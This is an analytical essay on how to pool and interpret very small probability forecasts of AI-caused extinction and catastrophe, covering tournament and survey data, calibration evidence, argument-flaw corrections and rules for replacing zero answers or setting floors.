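Rounding to the nearest power of ten has little effect on the pooled odds by itself. Each error is at most half an order of magnitude in either direction, and over 156 people such errors would typically shift the pooled odds by about 5%. The pooled odds can shift much more if the number of zeros is itself arbitrary. If the eight or so people with the lowest positive answers on AI had each written three more zeros after the decimal point, the pooled odds would have fallen by about 30%.

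A low answer may also reflect a person's general outlook as much as their views on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that estimates were highly correlated across topics, so participants who gave higher numbers for AI tended to give higher numbers for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too. Karger suggested that the correlation might come from beliefs about how fragile the world is or how well regulators respond to danger. If such a belief is correct and relevant, it belongs in the estimate. But if a few people answer far below the rest on every question, they pull every pooled forecast down, and if they are wrong, comparing the pools for several risks will not reveal the error.

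Habit alone does not explain the zeros. Ten people gave zero for nuclear war and only seven for AI, so at least three distinguished between the two risks, giving zero for nuclear war but not for AI. At least two of the seven who gave zero for AI did not give zero for extinction from all causes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public package of the tournament's data and code, identifies participants by anonymous codes and records the stage at which each forecast was made. Readers can use it to check whether the participant who put extinction from AI at one in 100 billion also gave that number for extinction from any cause. If so, the two answers together would leave nothing for nuclear war, asteroids or disease, and it would be hard to regard either as the result of a calculation. The lowest superforecaster answer for 2030 was zero at every stage, so months of exchanging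 arguments did not eliminate it.

The data files contain numbers and dates but not participants' reasons. An answer that stays the same from stage to stage doesn't reveal the reasons either, since someone who typed it without much thought may never have gone back to the question. The written arguments that participants exchanged are better evidence, but people who argue that extinction is very unlikely rarely explain why the answer should be one in 100 billion rather than one in 100 million.

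### Forecasts from 2026

More recent forecasts mostly concern catastrophe rather than extinction. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophic risk in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

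In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO reports the median forecast of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. It uses almost the same definition of catastrophe, at least 10% of the world's population killed.

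| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

None of these figures is an estimate of extinction, and the difference matters most for near dates. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, a hundred times their median for extinction by then. For 2100, their median for a catastrophe was 2.13%, less than six times their median for extinction. If the hundredfold ratio applied to the LEAP experts, their 0.3% for 2030 would correspond to about three in 100,000 for extinction. A question about extinction by 2030 would probably draw many more tiny answers than LEAP's question did.

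The assumption about AI progress also has its largest effect on the nearest date. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplies the experts' median by about 12 for 2030 and by 5 for the two later dates. One would expect this if much of the disagreement about 2030 is over how soon powerful AI will arrive.

The institute's summary of the wave gives medians but not the range or the lowest answers. A median of 0.3% could come from a panel in which nobody went below 0.1%, or from one in which four people in ten said one in a billion. The written rationales show that some forecasters gave low answers because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. They doubted that the harm would be that large, which is compatible with thinking AI is dangerous. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill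 at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%.

LEAP also calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share for this century was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Someone who gives two in a billion for AI and three in a billion for all causes has the same share as someone who gives 10% and 15%. The share therefore preserves some information from very low forecasts, however small they are, but it is undefined for someone who answers zero to both.

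The AI models' estimate for the shortest period, the twelve months after September 2026, was also small, at 0.01%. Their estimate for the end of 2030 was 0.47%, which is 47 times as high for a period just over four times as long, so they also placed most of the risk later. For 2050, their estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a factor of five, while those of the XPT's human forecasters differed by many orders of magnitude. However, the panel was only four closely related models from two companies, and they may have found the same published forecasts when they searched the web. The dashboard reports a median, so its 6% for 2050 would be the same if Opus 5 had answered one in a billion.

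According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model submits its probabilities every week with a short rationale and its main sources. Researchers could therefore check the reasons given for an unusually low forecast and whether the forecast stays the same from week to week when the news has not changed. However, a model, like a person, may have produced the number first and the reasons afterwards.

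## Whether very small stated probabilities prove accurate

If events that people call one in a million happened about that often, a forecaster's reasons for giving that number would matter less. Checking this takes an enormous number of forecasts, because almost none of the events should happen whether the forecasts are right or ten times too low.

### How many cases a tiny probability needs

Suppose someone gives low probabilities to *n* independent events and none of them happens. If each event had a true probability of *p*, the chance of this result was (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives the test satisfies

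$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. After 100 events that did not happen, the true rate could still be 3%.

| Claimed probability | Independent events needed, none of which happens |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. Even if all 38 had been about very unlikely events and none had happened, the true rate of such events could still have been nearly 8%.

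The numbers in the table are minimums and may not be enough. If the true rate is one in 10,000, 30,000 cases will contain three events on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. Three events in 30,000 cases would be consistent with any rate from about one in 3,400 to one in 48,000. The cases must also be independent. If ten thousand people each give the same event a one-in-a-million probability, their forecasts provide only one test.

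A few hundred answers can be enough to show that a forecaster's tiny probabilities are too low, while even millions may not be enough to confirm them. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to each of 1,000 separate events, and one of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that was one in a thousand, so the forecaster was either very unlucky or badly wrong.

Forecasts that are too high are harder to detect. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it, and the second does the same except when it is below 1%, when they report 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each forecaster would have to make around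 a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, or around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating very rare events.

That conclusion is right for ordinary track records but too strong in general. The required numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 140,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,400 would be enough. A tournament consisting only of unlikely events could therefore show that never going below 1% makes a forecaster less accurate. Determining whether "one in 10,000" was too high or too low by a factor of a few would still take tens of thousands of questions.

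### People who are almost certain

The best-known test of extreme confidence is from 1977. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and asked them to state the odds that each answer was right. Someone who gives odds of a million to one is claiming a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

| Stated odds of being right | Answers that should be wrong | Answers that were wrong |
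|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 12% to 19% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 4% to 10% |

(The ranges cover several experiments.) The participants were willing to stake money on the odds they had given, so the big numbers were not just a figure of speech.

The higher odds carried some information, because people who claimed a million to one were wrong less often than people who claimed a thousand to one. But the stated odds differed by a factor of a thousand, and the actual odds by a factor of six at most. (Being right 81% of the time corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1, and 96% to odds of 24 to 1.) A geometric mean of odds would have used the full thousandfold difference.

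This is the strongest direct evidence that people's very small probability estimates are unreliable, but it comes from ordinary volunteers answering quiz questions without practice. Many of their errors probably came from false memories or misread questions, and a superforecaster who spends weeks on a question will make fewer of both. Still, even careful people make some of these mistakes, and anyone who misunderstands one question in a thousand can't be right 999,999 times in a million, however well they reason about the rest.

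The test also differs from a forecast of extinction because each question had two possible answers, so a person who knew nothing would be wrong half the time. Knowing nothing about AI is not a similar reason to give extinction a 50% chance. The quiz therefore doesn't show that extinction from AI has a real probability of 4% to 10% when a forecaster gives it one chance in a million. People who move from odds of a thousand to one to a million to one seldom have a thousand times as much evidence, and this is the finding that does apply to forecasts of extinction.

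### Forecasts of a few percent

Large studies of real forecasts give a much better impression of human judgment, but they concern probabilities of a few percent or more.

In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities make people's forecasts more accurate. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments run by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Friedman's team took more than 750,000 forecasts from over 1,700 people, rounded each one to the middle of a wider category, and recalculated the Brier scores. If someone's 63% and 68% both meant the same vague "probably", rounding them to 65% should not have made the scores worse.

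Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, including when they were rounded to the seven categories that intelligence analysts use. A separate analysis found that rounding even to the nearest 10% made superforecasters' forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues reported that the loss did not depend on extreme forecasts, so people were making real distinctions in the middle of the scale too.

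These results are good evidence that a superforecaster's 3% differs from their 13%. They can't show whether one in 10,000 differs from one in a million, because the finest scale in the analysis had 101 categories, about one for each whole percentage. The Brier score also barely changes with differences near zero. In the version that the tournaments used, someone who says 50% when the true probability is 40% loses 0.02 points on average. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is 0.01% loses only about 0.0002, although their estimate is 100 times too high.

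*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, *PNAS*, October 2026) reports a much larger test, using about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. Tabarrok (2026) wrote "Can't beat that" about this result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

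According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, the 1,014,122 forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus and covered ten years and twelve subjects. They were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, before much of the relevant news had arrived. But forecasters overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of those involving elections, so good overall calibration can hide opposite errors in different subjects.

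Forecasts were too high on the subjects most similar to AI extinction. This is only weak evidence in favour of the low estimates, because the bias was on questions that resolve within a few years, while extinction would be an unprecedented event decades away.

Even a million questions provide very little evidence about the accuracy of tiny probabilities. If all 1,014,122 forecasts had been one in a billion and none of the events had happened, the 3/*n* rule would still have put the upper limit on the true rate at three in a million. Prediction markets also have trouble recording such low forecasts. Prices on Kalshi can't fall below one cent. Someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance can bet against it at that price, but they must tie up 99 cents to earn one, and may wait a year or more for it. When a savings account pays better, they have little reason to correct a price they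 consider 10,000 times too high.

A broader objection to judging forecasts by calibration is that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that a sports market could be perfectly calibrated by giving every team a 50% chance of winning. Similarly, a person who gave one in 10,000 to every event on a long list would be calibrated if one in 10,000 of them happened, even with no idea which. This matters a great deal for choosing between teams but less for extinction, where there is only one event and the panel disagrees about the size of the number.

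Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how calibration varies with the subject and the time remaining, using 292 million trades on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. He fitted a line to the log-odds:

$$\text{true log-odds} = a + b \times \text{log-odds of the price}$$

If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely events are priced too high. If *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. The slopes below are also from Kalshi, and the last column shows how often an event priced at five cents would happen if *a* were zero.

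| Contracts | Slope (*b*) | True chance at a price of 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, more than a month left | 1.73 | 0.6% |
| All subjects, more than a month left | 1.32 | 2.0% |
| Weather, less than an hour left | 0.69 | 12% |

Market prices for unlikely, distant events therefore tend to be too high, whereas the people in the 1977 experiments were much too confident. These results are compatible because a market price combines many people's views and can't easily fall very low, while individuals answering the quiz could give any odds they liked.

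If an analyst corrected a tiny forecast with one of these slopes, the result would depend almost entirely on which slope they chose. A forecast of one in a million would become one in 83 million with a slope of 1.32 and about one in 14,000 with a slope of 0.69. Le's main analysis leaves out every price below five cents, so no data support either correction for forecasts that small.

### The XPT's record so far

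The XPT is the only source that links forecasters' short-range accuracy to their own estimates of extinction. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, which is the tournament's most striking result so far. The Forecasting Research Institute reports it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, along with results on three other AI questions, about how well language models would score on standard tests.

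| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A single miss at 2.3% proves little, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 times. The four results together are harder to attribute to bad luck. If the questions were independent, the combined outcome would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so they were far from independent, and the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

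The surprise matters for tiny 2030 estimates because they depend on when powerful AI will arrive. In the earlier example, a forecaster reached one in a million by multiplying the superforecasters' 1% on the Bostrom question by a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction. Using the experts' 9% instead would give nine in a million. So the superforecasters' mistake about AI progress is a good reason to raise their near-term estimates, perhaps tenfold. It doesn't justify raising one in a million to several percent, because a forecaster who is wrong about how soon AI will arrive may still be right that it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

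Overall, the superforecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was nearly identical to that of the experts answering in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median expert expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

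The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks. An analyst therefore can't use these results to dismiss or favour people with tiny estimates. With only 38 questions, the institute could have missed a modest link.

The individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing will happen can look skilled for years on such questions. This is another reason to treat a good record on rare events as weak evidence of skill until it includes some that happened.

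AI systems might provide longer records, because a model can answer 30,000 questions about unlikely events far more cheaply than a panel of people. Researchers would still need 30,000 independent events with known outcomes, and a good result would show only that the model's "one in 10,000" could be trusted on questions of that kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and says that researchers need to learn how this success fades on less traditional ones.

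### When the argument is wrong

Where no track record exists, a tiny estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

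$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The catastrophe is unlikely even if it is flawed, again with a chance of one in a thousand. This gives

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the tenth member of a panel made this correction while the other nine said 5%, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 0.88% to 1.7%.

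A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also note that roughly 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and that hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. They divide an argument into the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations, any of which might fail. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the whole argument has about a 99.7% chance.

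However, most of the errors in the published statistics were slips in rounding or copying, which would usually not change the conclusion. If an analyst defines flaws more broadly, they become more common, but each one raises the probability of catastrophe by less. The correction to an estimate depends on the rate of flaws multiplied by that increase, so a high rate does not by itself make a tiny estimate untenable.

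How much a possible flaw in the argument raises the estimate depends on how likely the event is if the argument is flawed. The next table keeps the report's estimate of one in a billion and the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and changes only the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in a billion |
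| One in a million | Two in a billion |
| One in a thousand | One in a million |
| 10% | One in 10,000 |

Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of extinction from AI is one in a billion. Many informed people put it at several percent, and a sceptic who found that their own argument had failed would have to take those people's reasons more seriously. If the sceptic would then say 1%, they can justify one in a billion only if they put the argument's chance of failing below one in ten million. Informal arguments about how AI systems and governments will behave over the next 75 years can hardly be that secure. If the chance of failure were 10%, the sceptic's estimate would be at least 0.1%. The case is different for a physicist who calculates that a new experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, because even if the calculation is wrong, the reader may still think the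 disaster extremely unlikely on other grounds.

Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a flaw should raise a tiny estimate, even though a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower. An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by far more. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are very close to 100%. For a middling estimate, such as 10%, the true risk could just as well be lower as higher, and a small chance of error changes the estimate very little.

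A sceptic can defend a very small estimate better with several arguments than with one. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the possibility of error adds only one in a billion to the estimate, and a tiny forecast becomes defensible again. Sceptics about AI do give several reasons why humanity would survive, such as the people living in remote places and the warnings that smaller disasters would provide. But these reasons are only partly independent, because a sufficiently capable AI system that meant to kill everyone might both reach remote places and avoid giving any warning.

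The correction also applies to a report's calculation and not automatically to a person's forecast. A forecaster is supposed to state an overall probability, which already includes the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Someone who says one in 10,000 may have started from one in a billion and raised it for exactly this reason. An analyst who raised it again would count the same doubt twice. It would be better to ask the forecaster how likely their main argument is to fail, and what they would say if it did. The product of those two answers is a minimum for the forecast, and anyone whose original answer was far below it has something to explain. (Analysts can also use error rates to choose a floor for everybody's forecasts.)

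### Tiny probabilities with a long record

Some very small probabilities are well supported because they can be checked against death counts. Mellers and colleagues give the annual risk of death in the United States as one in 8 million from floods and one in 9 million from earthquakes. The country has more than 300 million people, so each year provides more than 300 million observations. A risk of one in 8 million means about 40 deaths a year, and one in 80 million means about four, so people can tell the two risks apart by counting deaths instead of relying on judgment.

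Long records can still mislead when deaths come in clusters. Mellers and colleagues put the annual risk from terrorist attacks at one in 3.5 million between 1970 and 2007. With an average population of around 250 million, this implies roughly 2,700 deaths over the 38 years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 alone killed nearly 3,000 people, so almost the entire figure comes from one day. An estimate based on records up to 2000 would have been far lower. Extinction is the extreme case of clustering because it would happen to everyone at once, so a year in which eight billion people survive counts as only one observation.

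A tiny probability of a global disaster can be sound, as estimates of asteroid risk show. Ord and colleagues mention an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for large impacts. No one could have observed that rate directly, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency declines with size. Astronomers can then extend that relationship to impacts larger than any that people have seen, and estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

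The geological record also limits how wrong the estimate could be. The impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs was 66 million years ago, and geologists have found no sign of a comparable one since. By the 3/*n* rule, the annual chance of such an impact is unlikely to be above about one in 22 million. If the experts' model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the true risk in that case were as high as this limit, the possibility of a flaw would add less than 5% to the original estimate of one in a billion. In the example from Ord and colleagues, the same chance of error multiplied the estimate by a thousand, because nothing limited the risk if the argument failed.

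### Whether AI extinction has a record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no comparable record for AI. Insurers can estimate someone's risk of a car accident from accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

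The history of AI also provides little evidence about whether these estimates are accurate. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without causing extinction. Under the 3/*n* rule, that excludes only an annual risk above about 4%, and a risk of 4% a year would make extinction by 2100 almost certain. Even this weak limit holds only if the systems of the 1960s were as dangerous as future ones will be.

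The long history of failed predictions that the world would end is a reasonable ground for caution about new ones, but it can't support a tiny probability of extinction. Even if a hundred independent predictions had all failed, the underlying rate of correct predictions could still be 3%. The record is also biased, because nobody would survive to add a correct prediction to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject two alternatives to a record. They argue that forecasters cannot derive a probability from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, because no well-tested theory covers technological progress and government policy. If forecasters rely on their own judgment instead, the number is a guess, and success at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at guessing the probability of AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the middle half of estimates from the XPT's AI experts ranged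 from 0.25% to 12%, and that the forecasters' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

This objection applies equally to high estimates, because if no record or theory supports an estimate of one in a million, none supports 10% either. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about high estimates, because they think governments might use them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models. They suspect that high estimates are inflated, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some people in the AI safety community may give a high number to show their commitment.

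They also give a reason based on scoring. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast that is much too low far more than one that is somewhat too high, so they say it is rational for a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report one near the top. This advice is roughly right, and following it does not inflate the forecast. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, depending on which of two arguments is correct. Their overall probability is the average, about 0.5%, which also has the best expected logarithmic score. It is near the top of the range because extinction is much more likely if the 1% argument is correct.

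Even without a record of past events, some estimates are more reasonable than others. Narayanan and Kapoor would dismiss somebody who predicted, without evidence, an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, though there is no record of alien landings. People can judge that a story requires many unlikely steps, or that nobody has given a good reason to believe it. But without a record, they can rarely say how unlikely it is to within a few orders of magnitude, especially when the answer format can shift their numbers by that much.

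That uncertainty makes the smallest answers harder to justify. A person who thinks the risk is probably one in a million, but gives a 10% chance that it is really 1%, should answer about 0.1%. To answer one in a million, they must be almost sure that the people who say 1% are wrong. Someone who has examined those people's arguments and found a decisive mistake might be justified in that confidence. But it is inconsistent to answer one in a million and also say that nobody can really know.

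## Replacing zeros and setting a floor

A single zero makes a panel's geometric mean of odds zero, so an analyst who pools forecasts this way has to adjust the answers first. The analyst can drop the zeros, replace them with a small number, or raise every answer below a chosen floor to that floor. Each option assumes something about what the people who wrote zero believed, and on extinction questions the choice can change the result severalfold.

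### Dropping zeros

Grilo dropped the seven zeros from the XPT's answers on extinction from AI by 2100, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive. In a geometric mean of odds, dropping a zero has the same effect as replacing it with the pooled value of the nonzero answers. A panel of ten with one zero and nine answers of 5% therefore gives a pool of 5%, and so does a panel with nine zeros and a single answer of 5%.

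Dropping a zero makes sense if the forecaster entered it in protest, but not if they meant "negligible", which is how Grilo interprets the XPT's zeros. If that interpretation is right, dropping them removes seven of the lowest estimates in the panel and makes the pooled forecast too high.

### Replacing zeros with a fixed number

In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) combined forecasts from more than 2,300 people on 166 geopolitical questions. Every question received at least one forecast of 0% and at least one of 100%, so an untreated geometric mean of odds would have been undefined for all 166. They changed each 0% to 1% and each 100% to 99% to keep extreme forecasts from dominating after conversion to log-odds. They also mention an earlier proposal to use 2% and 98%.

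The forecasters had answered to two decimal places, so the smallest positive forecast they could give was 0.01, or 1%. The substitution therefore merged "zero" with the next answer up, a modest change. Satopää and colleagues report that their results did not depend on the exact values substituted, as long as those values were reasonable.

That finding doesn't apply to extinction forecasts, because the reasonable replacements for a zero are much further apart. If a tenth of a panel answers zero, replacing those answers with 2% instead of 1% raises the pooled odds by about 7%, but using 1% instead of one in a quadrillion raises them about twentyfold. Satopää and colleagues also measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is almost the same for any two forecasts near zero.

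Suppose one person in a panel of ten answers zero, and the analyst pools the forecasts by averaging log-odds. Replacing the zero with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million lowers that person's base-10 log-odds by nine and the pooled log-odds by 0.9, which divides the pooled odds by about 8. If the other nine people all say 5%, the pooled probability falls from 1.7% to 0.22%. The answer of zero gives the analyst no evidence for preferring either substitute.

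### Replacing zeros with a low percentile

The substitute can instead come from the other forecasts, as it does in the Forecasting Research Institute's software package aggutils. Hickman and Jacobs (2023) explain in the package's manual, *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts*, that the package replaces each zero with a low percentile of the non-zero forecasts when calculating geometric means. The default is the 5th percentile, but the user can choose another. Similarly, forecasts of 100% are replaced with the 95th percentile by default. The manual for the next version, published under the same title (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024), gives the same rule.

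The substitute varies with the question, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how small "negligible" is for each risk. In the XPT, a zero would become about one in 1.1 million for AI, one in 140,000 for nuclear war and one in 6.6 million for natural causes. A person who wrote zero still counts as one of the more sceptical members of the panel.

The rule works less well in small panels. The code in *R/agg.R* calculates the percentile with the R language's standard function, which interpolates between neighbouring answers, using ordinary probabilities rather than log-odds. With fewer than 21 non-zero answers, the 5th percentile lies between the lowest two. The table applies the default rule to four panels of ten.

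| Forecasts | Each zero becomes | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of 5%, one zero | 5% | 5% |
| One of 5%, nine zeros | 5% | 5% |
| Eight of 1%, one of one in a million, one zero | 0.4% | 0.37% |
| Ten zeros | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |

In the third panel, the person who wrote zero counts as having given a probability 4,000 times that of the person who wrote one in a million. Dropping the zero would have given a slightly lower pooled forecast, 0.36%. The last row comes from a special case in the code, which enters a fixed 10<sup>−12</sup> percent, or one in 100 trillion, when everyone on a panel answers zero. If one of those ten people changed their answer to 5%, the pooled forecast would rise to 5%.

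The package also offers an extremized pool, which replaces zeros in the same way and then multiplies the average log-odds by a factor that approaches 1.73 in large panels. Multiplying enlarges any effect of the zero rule. It also assumes that forecasters started near 50% and moved too little, which hardly anyone forecasting extinction did. For the XPT's answers on AI, extremizing would lower the pooled forecast from 0.30% to about 0.004%.

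### The XPT with different treatments of zero

Grilo gives the geometric mean of the annual risk from AI, without the zeros, as 0.00548%. Over the 78 years to 2100 that amounts to 0.43%. (Pooling the answers for the whole period, instead of the annual figures, would give a slightly higher number, because the odds of the highest answers grow faster than their annual risks.) Since 7 of the 163 people answered zero, replacing each zero with a small probability *s* gives

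$$\text{new pool} \approx 0.43\% \times \left(\frac{s}{0.43\%}\right)^{7/163}$$

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Pool for extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Replace with 1% | 0.44% |
| Drop | 0.43% |
| Replace with the 5th percentile (1 in 1.1 million) | 0.30% |
| Replace with the lowest positive answer (1 in 100 billion) | 0.18% |
| Replace with 1 in a quadrillion | 0.12% |
| Leave as zero | 0 |

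(If the substitute is one in a quadrillion for each year, and not for the whole period, the pool is 0.15%.)

Replacing the zeros with 1%, as Bates did in his survey, gives a higher pooled forecast than leaving out the seven people who answered zero. This may suit a survey in which most answers are well above 1%, but here 1% is more than twice the pooled forecast of everyone else.

The choice of substitute has less effect on the XPT because its panel is large. The zeros make up about 4% of the panel, so making the substitute ten times smaller divides the pooled odds by only 1.10. Going from one in a million to one in a quadrillion divides them by 2.4, compared with 8 in the panel of ten. The analyst's choice therefore matters much more for a group of ten specialists with one zero. The superforecasters' own pool is also more sensitive to this choice than the table suggests, because they gave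 six of the XPT's seven zeros.

With every positive substitute in the table except the lowest, a more sceptical answer can raise the pooled estimate, which no sensible method should allow. The 5th-percentile rule counts an answer of zero as one in 1.1 million but leaves about eight lower positive answers unchanged. If the person who answered one in 100 billion had written zero instead, the pooled estimate would have risen by about 7%. In a panel of ten, the rise can be more than tenfold, whether the analyst drops the zero or uses the default rule in aggutils.

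### Clipping and adding a constant

In clipping, the analyst chooses a floor and raises every answer below it to the floor, usually with a matching ceiling for high answers. With a floor of 0.01%, answers of zero, one in a trillion and one in a million all become 0.01%. A lower answer can therefore never produce a higher pooled forecast, as it can when only zeros are replaced.

A floor also limits how far one person can move the pooled forecast. If nine members of a ten-person panel say 5%, a floor of 0.01% keeps the tenth from lowering the pooled forecast below 2.7%.

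Another method adds a small constant *c* to every probability and rescales:

$$p' = \frac{p+c}{1+2c}$$

The rescaling keeps the probabilities of extinction and survival adding up to 100%. If *c* is one in a million, zero becomes one in a million, one in a million becomes two in a million, and 5% hardly changes. This sets a floor while preserving the order of the answers, although one in a billion and one in a trillion become almost equal.

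Adding the constant amounts to assuming that each forecast has a small chance of being worthless, and that the probability of extinction would then be 50%. For a *c* of one in a million, that chance is about two in a million. An analyst who thinks the probability of extinction would be lower than 50% if the forecast were worthless can assume a larger chance of worthlessness and get nearly the same result.

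The drawback of the soft version is that it raises everyone's answer, including the answers of people who have already allowed for being wrong. The change is trivial for someone at 5%, but it doubles the answer of someone whose allowance had brought them exactly to *c*, whereas clipping would leave that answer unchanged.

### The XPT with different floors

The published summary of the AI answers gives the minimum, maximum, mean, median, 5th and 95th percentiles, and geometric mean. Many sets of 156 positive answers would fit those figures, so they determine the effect of a floor only to within a range, which the middle column below shows. The last column uses one plausible set of answers, drawn from a smooth curve that passes through the percentiles and matches the geometric mean. Every row also raises the zeros to the floor.

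| Floor | Possible range of the pool | Estimate from a smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.32% to 0.52% | 0.39% |
| 0.01% | 0.50% to 1.3% | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 0.63% to 2.2% | 1.3% |

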